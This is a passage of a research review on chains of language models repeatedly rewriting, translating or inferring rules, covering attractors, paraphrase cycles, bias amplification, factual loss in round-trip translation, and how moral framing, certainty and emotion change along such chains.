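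Reaching the same endpoint from any start isn't enough to show sampling. On lifespans, all six models converged to similar distributions from any start, and Cui and Yu class them all as sampling there. But a model that answered "78" to every age up to 78 would also converge from any start, without sampling. The lifespan result does rule out copying. A model going by the age alone would copy, since the likeliest lifespan for a man met at 40 would then be 40.

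Dependence on the starting point can also mislead if the chains are short. Suppose a sampler had a U-shaped prior for coins (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.2, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1). After 12 rounds of ten flips, about 62% of the starting difference would remain, and the chain would be hard to distinguish from GPT-4o-mini's.

### When the most probable answer wins

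Zhu and Griffiths assumed that models sample, but Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, assumed that they maximise. A model that reads examples and writes more of them would in effect pick the most probable rule behind the examples and write from it. They derive that a long enough chain of such learners puts all its probability on the rule with the highest prior probability. If two rules had priors of 0.55 and 0.45, a chain of samplers would keep using both in those proportions, while a chain of maximisers would end up using only the first.

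This claim is too strong if it covers all maximisers. In the lying example, maximisers could end up holding rule A only half the time, although its prior was 0.8. Ren and colleagues say that their assumptions won't hold exactly for every system but that they expect the general trend to survive, so much of the support for the claim has to come from their experiments.

In the first experiment, a model has to work out which of five objects turn on a light. Each object can be on, off or undetermined, which makes 243 possible rules. In each round the model reads examples, writes down a rule, and generates new examples from it for the next round. Ren and colleagues ran this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. The probability was spread over many rules at first, then became concentrated on almost a single rule, and this happened sooner at lower temperatures.

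The researchers planted a bias to see which rule would take over. They renamed the fifth object "screen" and added to the instructions a remark about turning off the screen, in six versions of different strength. When the starting examples left the rule fairly open, rules with the screen off took over under five of the six versions. Stronger evidence for other objects slowed or stopped the takeover. This effect doesn't show that the models maximise, because more evidence also slows a chain of samplers, and the first six rounds are too few to tell maximisers from samplers.

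They also added a filter between rounds. Without it, errors accumulated, and GPT-3.5's final rule explained on average 4.8 of the 8 examples the chain had started from. An outside program that checked each rule against those examples raised the average to 7.7. The filter did not reduce the planted bias, however, as 80% of the chains ended with the screen off, compared with 70% without the filter. Rules with the screen off fitted the examples as well as their rivals did, so the check did not reject them. A filter on accuracy would also fail to stop a drift among moral framings that are all consistent with the facts.

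In another experiment, the models read 20 acronyms with their expansions, such as "IL" for "infinite loop", and wrote 20 more without stating a rule. The new acronyms became the next round's examples. Ren and colleagues counted how many acronyms were common English words. Chains that began with 4, 6, 8 or 10 common words among the 20 ended with between 93% and 98% common words, while those that began with 2 rose from 10% to 44%. When only uncommon acronyms could pass to the next round, the share stayed at 50% or below.

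Ren and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeatedly retrained Llama 2 7B on rankings of its own answers. The answers grew longer as training went on, until the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise ones.

The later paper *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* extends the framework to ten generations of retraining and measures how regularly sentences with similar meanings take similar forms. This regularity rose to 0.47 at the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, whereas steady amplification of one bias would move it in only one direction. The paper describes its link to the theorem as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

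### Answers that fit no prior

Sampling and maximising both assume that a model has a prior and combines it with evidence by Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested that assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property. If a Bayesian learner predicts 60% heads, then draws some imaginary flips from its own prediction and adds them to the evidence, its prediction should still be 60% on average, since it has learned nothing new. In three experiments, they found violations of this property and found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink as it should with more data. They conclude that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

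A chain of such learners may still converge. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) replace the exact probabilities in a Gibbs sampler with a model's answers. They point out that the chain has a single long-run distribution as long as every answer keeps some chance of appearing. This holds even if no joint distribution fits the answers, in which case the long-run distribution is a compromise among them.

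In the lying example, people who hold each rule give its typical verdict 90% of the time. Suppose a model adopts rule A 90% of the time after hearing "fine" and 30% of the time after "wrong". By Bayes' rule, the first figure implies a prior of 0.5 for A and the second a prior of about 0.79, so no single prior fits both. The chain still converges, to a share of about 0.69 for A, and a researcher who saw only the endpoint would report 0.69 as the model's prior.

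Choi and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a task with a known right answer, drawing whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal probability. When the base model drew numbers one at a time, the results were far from even, and the chain corrected much of the error. Instruction tuning added a bias that carried over into the chain.

### Does a model have one prior or many?

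A more basic objection is that a language model has no prior of its own, because its answers shift with the prompt's wording, the examples in it, and any character it asks the model to play. A model told to answer as a strict schoolteacher may infer a different rule about lying from the same verdicts than one told to answer as a comedian. Ren and colleagues shifted the results of their chains with one remark about a screen. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-3 favoured relationships where one quantity rises with the other, and a few examples in the prompt shifted this preference.

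Ren and colleagues define the prior as the probabilities a model gives to the possible rules after it has read the instructions and before it has read any examples. The prior therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. This is enough for the theorem, because a fixed-model chain repeats the same instructions in every round. People's priors also depend on context, since a person expects different things of a friend and a salesman.

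The reply works, but it makes the result much narrower. An endpoint of 0.8 for rule A describes only one model under one set of instructions. To generalize about the model, a researcher has to run the chain with many wordings of the instructions and check whether the endpoints differ more between models than between wordings. If they don't, the endpoints mostly reflect the instructions.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, try to separate a model's prior from the effect of the prompt without using a chain or assuming that models are Bayesian. They take the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of answers under many prompts, and model their logarithms as the sum of a prior common to all prompts, an effect of the particular prompt, and noise. They tested the method by asking small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2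 models how far a cipher had shifted the letters of a text. The text was random, so no shift was more likely than another, yet each model had its own clear preferences. The method requires the researcher to specify the size of each prompt's effect beforehand. That effect is zero by design for random letters, but unknown for an instruction like "answer as a strict schoolteacher". The data also don't determine whether to treat such an instruction as an effect added to a common prior or as a change of prior.

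### What a chain of moral judgements would look like

No published iterated-learning study of language models appears to use moral judgements as the hypotheses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* reviews earlier chains on the drift of text, cooperation, invented languages and retraining. *Searching for Structure* (2024), for instance, starts from a random artificial language and has each generation learn part of the previous one's vocabulary. Moral rules would suit the method well, and the lying example is already close to an experimental design.

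A model would read three verdicts on harmless lies from one person and choose between rule A (a lie is wrong only if it hurts someone) and rule B (every lie is wrong). A program would then produce three new verdicts from the chosen rule, giving the rule's typical verdict 70% of the time. The prompt would state that people follow their rule at this same rate, so that the model and the program use the same likelihoods. The program should also shuffle the order of the two rules and draw new lies from a large pool each time, so that a tendency to pick the first option isn't mistaken for a moral one.

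It would be a mistake to copy the coin task and ask how many of 100 lies this person would condemn. A model that repeated the proportion it saw would drift to "all" or "none", which would look like moral extremism.

With two rules and three verdicts, the whole chain follows from four numbers: how often the model chooses A after hearing "wrong" zero, one, two or three times. A researcher can ask each of the four questions a few hundred times and calculate the endpoint. The four numbers also show what kind of learner the model is. If the prior for A is 0.8, they should look like this:

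| Verdicts of "wrong" | Sampler chooses A | Maximiser chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 of 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 24% | 0% |
| Long-run share of A | 80% | 96% |

Each of the model's four numbers also implies a prior by Bayes' rule. If the four priors agree, the model behaves like a sampler on this task, and the theorem's interpretation of the endpoint holds. If they disagree, the endpoint is the kind of compromise Choi and colleagues describe. Repeating the questions under a dozen wordings and a few personas would show how much of the answer comes from the model rather than the wording or persona.

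Such a chain would reveal which rules the model expects other people to hold, because the model has to infer the rule behind someone else's verdicts. Studying the model's own verdicts requires a design closer to the acronym experiment. The model would read ten judged cases and then judge ten new ones, with no rule stated. This is more like how moral content would pass between models in practice. However, nobody can write down the likelihoods for this design, so a researcher could see where the verdicts settle but couldn't work out a prior from them.

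## Where does repeatedly rewritten text settle, and what decides it?

When a model repeatedly rewrites a text, the text usually drifts toward properties the model tends to produce, and it drifts faster when the instruction allows more change. The wording may keep changing for hundreds of rounds after properties such as tone have settled. A chain can also get stuck near its starting text, especially at a low temperature.

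### 1,800 chains

Perez and colleagues ran chains with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each chain repeated one of three instructions for 50 rounds:

- rephrase the text without modifying its meaning
- take inspiration from the text to create a new, original one
- continue the text

The chains started from 20 human-written texts: five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Perez and colleagues ran each combination of model, instruction and text five times at a temperature of 0.8, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 rewritten texts.

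Programs then scored the texts on four properties. The researchers had chosen starting texts that varied widely on each. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and comes from a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. Difficulty uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Length is the number of characters.

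One starting text was an angry comment in which a veteran tells another user that they are not friends and calls him ignorant, arrogant and hypocritical. After 50 rounds with GPT-3.5, the rephrasing chain had produced a short, calm message ending the friendship because the other person won't apologise. The inspiration chain had produced an appeal for authentic relationships, full of empathy and gratitude, and the continuing chain had produced a farewell to a dead friend. Even the rephrasing chain, where the model was told to keep the meaning, turned a denial that the two were friends into the end of a friendship.

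Perez and colleagues also found that, for most combinations, scores moved further from their first-round distribution over the 50 rounds. This happened more often under the two open-ended instructions. With one of the starting texts, Mistral 7B's first rewrite was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine rounds Llama's was much less toxic, so comparing single responses would have led someone to pick the wrong model for a long chain.

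### Position and strength as formulas

To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues plot each chain's final score against its starting score and fit a straight line:

final value = I + s × starting value

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 0, every text ends at I wherever it started. If s is 1 and I is 0, texts on average end where they began. The researchers then assume that a second chain of 50 rounds, starting from the end of the first, would follow the same line. After k such chains:

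value = L + sᵏ × (starting value − L), where L = I / (1 − s)

The line leaves only L unchanged, since L = I + sL. If s is between −1 and 1, sᵏ shrinks toward zero as k grows, and the text's value approaches L. So L is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength.

Suppose a property is scored from 0 to 1, and the line has a slope of 0.36 and an intercept of 0.32. The position is 0.32/0.64 = 0.5 and the strength is 0.64. A text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.644 after one chain of 50 rounds and to 0.552 after a second.

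If the pull in this example is the same in every round, each round removes about 2% of the remaining distance from 0.5, and the strength over ten rounds would be only 0.18. Strengths from ten-round and fifty-round experiments therefore aren't directly comparable, although positions are.

As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten rounds alone and compared them with the texts' scores after 50 rounds. They judged by eye that the scores had moved toward the estimated attractors.

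### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

The researchers fitted a statistical model that treats each attractor's strength as the sum of contributions from the instruction, the language model and the property. The table gives the range in which each difference lies with 95% probability under the statistical model.

| Stronger attractor | Weaker attractor | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
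| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 0.03 to 0.31 |

The order of the instructions suggests that giving the model more freedom strengthens attractors, but continuing a text differs from rephrasing it in other ways too. Perez and colleagues therefore held the instruction fixed and varied only how much change it allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". With Llama 3 8B, allowing more change strengthened the attractors for every property except length. The researchers think length was the exception because the wording limits how much the meaning can change, not the length.

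Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero in every condition. Positivity barely changed under the rephrasing instruction, but rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.45 on the two-point scale under the two open-ended instructions. A text rephrased fifty times may therefore lose its insults but stay negative in tone. None of the four scores measures moral framing, so these results don't show whether the text keeps it.

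The choice of language model affected both where texts ended and how fast they got there. Texts became shorter on average under GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer under GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Perez and colleagues found no significant differences between language models in the attractor's position for length or difficulty, but their statistical model could hardly have detected any. It appears to assume in advance that each language model shifts the position by around one unit, which for length means one character. That assumption alone gives a range about 5.5 units wide for the difference between two language models. The ranges the researchers report are almost exactly that wide, so the data had hardly any effect on them.

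At least in Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors when the task was to rephrase a text or take inspiration from it, but not when the task was to continue it. Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness loosens the constraints of a restrictive instruction but has little effect when the instruction is already open-ended.

Perez and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The tuned versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. Tuning strengthened the pull toward the attractor for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty, while the positions of the attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly changed. The researchers propose that tuning strengthens the pull when people agree about what they want, as they do about insults, and weakens it when their tastes differ.

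There is a simpler explanation for the difficulty result. Base models often continue a prompt when asked to rephrase it, and continuing text produced the strongest attractors. If the base models were in effect continuing the text, they would be pulled harder toward their usual level of difficulty regardless of people's tastes. But this wouldn't explain the opposite result for toxicity.

The main results held up with 100 starting texts instead of 20 and with five wordings of each instruction, but both checks used only Llama 3 8B.

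### What a straight line can't show

Perez and colleagues report that all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property have an attractor. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because their definition requires only a slope between −1 and 1. A slope of 0.98 qualifies, although a text would then need about 1,700 rounds to lose half of its starting distance from the attractor. The attractor's position is also very uncertain at that slope, since an intercept of 0.01 puts it at 0.5 and an intercept of 0.02 puts it at 1.0. One position estimated from the first ten rounds fell outside the range of the plot.

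Measurement noise also lowers the slope. Suppose a model preserves a text's positivity perfectly, but the dictionary gives different scores to different wordings of the same content. A text whose original wording scored too high will probably score lower after rewording, and one that scored too low will probably score higher. If the variance of these errors is a quarter of the variance in the starting texts' true scores, the slope falls from 1 to 1/1.25 = 0.8. The formula then gives an attractor of strength 0.2 at the average starting score, even though there is no pull.

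Longer chains could separate the two explanations. If a slope of 0.8 after 50 rounds comes from a pull, it should fall to 0.64 after 100 rounds. If it comes from noise, it should stay at 0.8, because the scores shift at the first rewording and then don't change on average. Noise can't explain cases such as toxicity, where the scores visibly moved to a new region. It could explain much of the weak attraction in positivity under rephrasing, where the distribution hardly changed.

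A straight line can also represent only one attractor, but the positivity scores for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B clustered around two peaks. If 70% of chains end at 0.8 and 30% at −0.8, regardless of where they start, the line is flat at 0.32. The formula then gives an attractor at 0.32 with the maximum strength of 1, though no text ends near there. If instead starting texts are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and every positive text ends at 0.9 and every negative one at −0.9, the slope is 1.35 and the formula gives no attractor, although there are two.

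In the paper, Llama 3 8B settles at a lower positivity than four of the other models. This might mean that its texts become more neutral, or that more of its chains end up at the negative peak. A histogram of the final scores would show which, but a position and a strength can't.

Chains may have many more than two endpoints. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Hintze and colleagues repeatedly turned pictures into descriptions and the descriptions into new pictures. Their 700 chains, run at seven temperatures, ended in 12 visual motifs.

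Some chains also change abruptly. When Mistral 7B continued a text about making xiangqi (Chinese chess) more accessible, one round produced 12 hashtags and the next 283. By round 45 the text consisted of hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues discussed the hashtags separately and removed them before their main analysis so that a few extreme lengths wouldn't distort it. The texts in these chains later returned to their earlier length, so even a jump this large may be temporary.

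### Rewriting in circles

The four scores measure broad properties, and they can settle while the sentences in a chain keep changing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the wording in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* and found that it tends to alternate between two versions.

Eight models paraphrased English sentences for 15 rounds, and some of them also paraphrased Chinese sentences. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7 the filibuster was a "safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating, in round 8 it was a "protection to stop" a majority from overpowering, and in round 9 it was again a "safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating.

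To measure this, they compare each text with the one from two rounds earlier. The edit distance between two texts is the share of characters one has to change to turn one into the other. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance over two rounds, so a chain that alternates perfectly scores 1:

| Model (English sentences) | Periodicity score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
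| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 |

For comparison, a direct paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68 from its source, which would give a score of 0.32. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone can't distinguish alternation from no change. Comparing all pairs of rounds shows that the text alternates, because even rounds resemble each other more than they resemble odd ones.

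The cycle arises because one paraphrase can undo another. If the most likely rewording of "prevent" is "stop", and the most likely rewording of "stop" is "prevent", the chain alternates between them. Wang and colleagues measured how probable each text was given the one before it, and how probable the earlier text was given the later one. Both probabilities rose until the model was about as likely to go back as to go forward. When they showed the model the previous version along with the current one and asked for something different from both, the chain moved in cycles of three.

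The same pattern appeared when models polished or simplified text, and when they switched a text between formal and informal style or between English and Chinese. The two switching cases are weaker evidence, because the instruction itself alternates and a text in Chinese has to differ from the English one before it.

The cycle was hard to break. It persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, when they alternated among four models, and when they raised the temperature as high as 1.5. Above that, the output became nonsense. A long prompt requiring varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, the researchers altered 5% of each text between rounds, which lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

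Part of this stability comes from the experiment's design. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and passed on the one the model rated most probable, so their chains behaved more like greedy decoding than sampling. When they passed on one of the ten at random, the cycles weakened with little loss of meaning. Passing on the least probable one weakened the cycles further but changed the meaning more.

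A cycle in the wording can also hide a change in what a text claims. One starting text declared that Australia is the best country in the world. Within four rounds, GPT-4o-mini had weakened this to "often viewed as one of the best countries globally". The original claim did not return in the next three rounds, while the model kept swapping synonyms in the surrounding sentences. On average, most models' paraphrases lost some similarity of meaning in the first round and little after that, but an average over a whole text easily misses a single weakened claim.

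### Facts lost in translation

Round-trip translation does more damage. In an example from *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Llama 3.1 8B translated a news item into Thai and back 100 times. The original reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrote off a passing car. By round 10, the story was that a bus had been fined because a rock came loose from it. By round 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and by round 100 the compensation went to a small car. The party at fault became the victim over several translations.

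The researchers had language models translate 150 news stories, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts from English into one of six other languages and back, for 100 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked what share of each new version's factual claims the original supports. For news stories, this share fell about four and a half times as steeply through Thai as through French when Llama translated, and more than five times as steeply when Mistral 7B did.

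French, German and Dutch preserved facts best, and the researchers link this partly to the alphabet they share with English and partly to the amount of training text in each language. The results for Vietnamese favour the second explanation. Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet, but Mistral lost facts in news stories slightly faster through Vietnamese than through Chinese.

When two or more models took turns translating a text through French and Thai in random order, the original still supported only 6% to 8% of the text's claims after ten rounds. With Chinese and German added, it supported 5%. All of these chains had fallen to 4% by round 100. They are only roughly comparable, since a round through four languages takes five translations and a round through two takes three.

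The starting text also matters. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) points out that some sentences degrade quickly no matter which system translates them. A model's score in a chain experiment therefore partly reflects how easily the starting sentences degrade.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, a bridge language close to English, a stricter prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing details, and a low temperature each reduced the damage. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Rephrasing within English also lost facts, more steadily, and was still losing them after 100 rounds.

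The factual score measures whether the original supports each claim in the new version, but not whether each claim in the original survives, so it can miss the loss of moral content. A version that dropped the only remark about unfairness and changed nothing else would score perfectly. The score also compares each version only with its own original, so it can't show whether different documents were converging or degrading separately.

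### When variety grows and when it shrinks

Geng and colleagues show that a chain with an attractor can gain or lose variety, depending on where it starts.

Suppose there are only three possible sentences, A, B and C, and a model rewrites any of them as A half the time and B half the time. If 100 chains all start at A, about half are at A and half at B after one round, so variety rises. If the chains instead start evenly divided among A, B and C, C disappears and variety falls. Entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a chain's sentence, rises from 0 to about 1 in the first case and falls from 1.58 to about 1 in the second.

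Rewriting is balanced if, for every sentence, the probabilities of reaching it from each possible starting sentence add up to exactly 1. Balanced rewriting can never reduce variety. In the example, these probabilities add up to 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. Language models are also unbalanced, because they turn many different sentences into stock phrases and few into odd ones.

Differences between chains with different starting points can only shrink or stay the same. Geng and colleagues prove this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which never grows when both go through the same rewriting step. In the example, chains from A and chains from C can't be told apart after one round. But the proof allows differences to last forever, as they would if a model always replaced "begin" with "start" and "start" with "begin".

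Geng and colleagues took the first sentences of 450 documents and had four models rephrase each one for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon began repeating one sentence or cycling through a few. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 7B alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue".

Sampling produced many more distinct sentences, but not necessarily new ideas. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B expanded the same five-word sentence to 36 words by round 50, saying that the prologue sets the stage, offers essential background and lays a solid foundation for events to unfold logically. None of this was in the original. The model added a little more in each round of what it tends to write about prologues.

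Longer starting sentences also generally led to more distinct sentences, with a correlation of 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini on book summaries under sampling, but only 0.23 on film scripts. Alternating prompts or models added variety but did not eliminate repeats. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred, although some short sentences inside them, such as "Hooray for best friends!", stayed the same through all 50 rounds.

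These results help to explain how temperature affects facts and attractors. At a low temperature, a chain quickly enters a loop near its starting text and stays there, so it preserves the facts and its tone depends on that text. Such a loop resembles the sinks in Griffiths and Kalish's theory, which are states that a chain never leaves. At a higher temperature, the chain can leave the loop, lose facts and drift toward the attractor. A low temperature therefore leaves the model's bias in place and mostly just prevents the chain from reaching the attractor.

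Fifty rounds weren't enough for the sentences to settle. Geng and colleagues extended GPT-4o-mini's sampled chains to 500 rounds:

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences in 50 rounds (average) | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Distinct sentences in 500 rounds (average) | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains still producing new sentences in rounds 451–500 | 67% | 66% | 76% |

They then used the first 250 rounds to estimate how often each chain moves between its most common sentences, and calculated the stationary distribution this implies. This distribution predicted the second half slightly worse than assuming that each sentence would be as frequent as before. The chains had not reached a stationary distribution, and treating round 50 as the endpoint for wording would have been wrong.

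This is consistent with the results of Perez and colleagues, because Geng and colleagues count two sentences as different if a single comma differs. Toxicity scores ignore such changes, so they can stay stable while the wording varies. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes the same pattern in GPT-5.5, which repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine learning papers under an instruction to preserve every claim and number. The abstracts quickly reached what the paper calls a "soft fixed-point region", where the model kept adjusting punctuation, hyphens and minor phrasing in otherwise stable texts.

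## What happens to moral framing and moral emotion along a chain?

No published experiment appears to have passed a moral story or dilemma through a chain of language models, or scored each text in a chain on a standard list of moral concerns. The closest evidence comes from Ghafouri and Ferrara, whose chains carried a conflict of values, claims made with varying certainty, and posts full of anger or disgust. Most of the disgust disappeared within ten rounds, and mentions of who held each opinion often disappeared too. Anger lasted for a hundred rounds, but a single rewrite for a human reader then often removed it.

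### One instruction, a hundred times

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains per text with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash at its default temperature of 1. After the hundred rounds of sharing the important parts, they made one more call in each chain, asking the model to share the information with a human reader. This last step changed little in most of their experiments, but it changed the emotional posts a great deal.

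They scored the texts partly by counting words and phrases and partly with ratings from a language model. For the emotional posts, that model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI.

### Whose objection was it?

One starting text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in it, such as names, figures, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 survived 100 rounds, and most of the loss came in the first 20. The name of the city survived in every chain. Quotations, percentages, claims and hedges had half-lives of one to three rounds, the point by which half of the chains had lost them.

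In the article, a councilman who voted against the library plan argues that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget likely to grow, citing a 2019 parks project that cost 40% more than planned. The final version from one chain omits the councilman and describes the library project as having a high probability of delays and "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". This turns a named person's objection into a feature of the project and uses a past figure about parks as a forecast for the library, so readers can no longer tell who objects or whether he has a good reason.

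Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression without substitution, because the texts shrank to about 50 words while staying close in meaning to the original. Their own examples don't fully support this, since a chain told to share the important parts can also invent some. The same library text gives January 2024 as the start of construction, although the article gave no year. Another chain began with a flat five-sentence post about a new job in Seattle and ended with a person looking for housing in one of three named areas, with a strict requirement to be near the light rail. The writer's last day at the old job, March 15th, became the start date of the new one.

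### From opinions to frameworks

The text closest to a moral disagreement was about what organisations should do with personal data. One view favoured broad access because institutions can learn from the data, another favoured limits because misuse can harm people, and a third focused on trust between institutions and the people whose data they hold. The text attributed each view to someone ("one perspective emphasizes", "some observers suggest") and ended with the point that every approach has drawbacks.

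After 100 rounds, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained. The share of texts that still acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Words typical of analytical frameworks, such as "pillars" and "dimensions", rose from 3.4% to 5.9% of all words, and instructional wording, such as "ensure" and "must balance", from 1.1% to 3.1%. Numbered or bulleted structures, which the original didn't have, appeared about once per text. The final version that Ghafouri and Ferrara showed to readers lists "three primary trade-offs" in managing data, such as utility against security, each on a numbered line.

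A check for moral vocabulary might find little wrong with that version, since all its considerations would count as morally relevant, but it doesn't mention anyone who holds them. In the earlier example of closing a town centre to cars, the equivalent change would turn "people who can't afford to live nearby say that this is unfair to them" into "planners must balance access and equity", which still mentions fairness but no longer reports anyone's complaint.

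A model rated each text from 1 (presents viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (provides an analytical structure). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, which Ghafouri and Ferrara treat as a general shift toward frameworks. But the standard deviation at the end was 1.88, nearly the largest possible with that average. If the ratings were whole numbers, at least 85% of the final texts must have scored either 1 or 5, so very few chains ended near the average. About half ended as pure frameworks, and roughly a third were still pure accounts of people's views.

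The claim that the chains restructured the debate without telling readers what to do also holds on average but not for every chain. The average rating for prescriptive language rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale. But the standard deviation of 1.46 means that at least one text in eight scored 4 or 5, so a minority of chains ended by telling readers fairly explicitly what to do.

The count of surviving perspectives is less reliable than it looks, because a perspective counted as present only if the text contained at least two keywords on its topic. A text that shrinks to a quarter of its length will lose keywords even if it expresses the same idea in fewer words. The version that Ghafouri and Ferrara showed to readers mentions operational benefits, misuse of data and trust, so a human judge might well find all three perspectives in it, though very briefly expressed. The loss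 of attribution is easier to see directly in the text.

### Moderate confidence

Moral texts also differ in how assertively they make their claims. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with ten short texts on the link between artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the link "speculative" to one that called it "mathematical fact". The texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 rounds, the cautious texts had become firmer and the extreme ones milder, and the ten averages lay within 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4. In Perez and colleagues' terms, the attractor has a position of about 4.4 and a strength of about 0.9 over 100 rounds.

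This seems to conflict with the library article, which lost its hedges almost at once. Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret that loss as "certainty inflation", in which tentative claims reach the end of the chain without their qualifications. If hedges disappear, an extremely confident text should not become more cautious.

The apparent conflict arises because Ghafouri and Ferrara measured different things in the two experiments. In the library article, they tracked two particular hedges: the councilman's remark that the budget was likely to grow and the mayor's acknowledgement of other priorities. In the sweetener texts, they rated the overall tone. A chain can delete every hedge an author wrote and still produce a hedged text, because the model adds its own. The final library text has "potential" overruns, and one of the final sweetener texts has "may not be as effective" and "inconclusive".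 Ghafouri and Ferrara did not rate the certainty of the library texts, so they inferred the inflation of certainty from the missing phrases. Together, the two experiments support the conclusion that the model's usual degree of doubt replaces the author's.

Texts can end with the same moderate confidence and still leave readers with opposite impressions. One cautious text about sweeteners, which originally mentioned that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere", ended as a claim that people typically cancel out the saved calories by eating more later in the day, so sweeteners may disappoint. One of the most assertive texts ended as a bland statement that people use sweeteners to reduce calorie intake and manage their weight.

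Nobody has run this test on moral claims, and the result may not carry over, because developers train models to be balanced about some moral questions and firm about others. Lowering "slavery was wrong" to 4.4 out of 10 would be a much worse failure than toning down a claim about sweeteners, and a model might not do it.

### Disgust disappears and anger stays

For moral emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five social media posts, each announcing that the writer is leaving a company after five years and moving to Seattle for a new job. In the angry post, the company has betrayed the writer and forced them out. In the disgusted post, the company is corrupt and morally bankrupt, its people are vile, and the writer feels a need to wash off the contamination. The other three posts express anxiety, joy and hope.

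GPT-OSS-20B then chose which of the five emotions best described each text. The table gives the share of texts for which it still chose the original emotion.

| Original emotion | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After one more rewrite, for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

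After 100 rounds, 61% of the texts that started as disgust counted as hope and 33% as anxiety. Most of the texts that started as hope counted as joy.

The loss of disgust is well supported. The judge also rated how strongly each text expressed each emotion, from 0 to 5, and the disgust score of these texts fell from 5.0 to 1.57. The claim that disgust *became* hope is weaker, because the judge had to choose one of five emotions and "neutral" wasn't among them. For a plain notice that someone is moving to Seattle for a new job, hope is probably the nearest label. The final scores fit this reading, since hope (2.95) was not far above anxiety (2.49). The original disgusted post also already scored 1.36 for hope, perhaps because the writer is "finally escaping". However, the hope score of the angry posts rose from 0.02 to 1.51, so the model does seem to add some hope.

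It is unclear how positive the disgusted posts became, because the paper gives two different averages for the same texts at round 100, 4.09 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions survive but complex ones, which involve moral evaluation or thoughts of the future, do not. This explanation has two problems. Psychologists who list basic emotions, such as Paul Ekman, usually include disgust. And the angry post kept its label in 94% of chains, even though it makes a moral accusation of betrayal.

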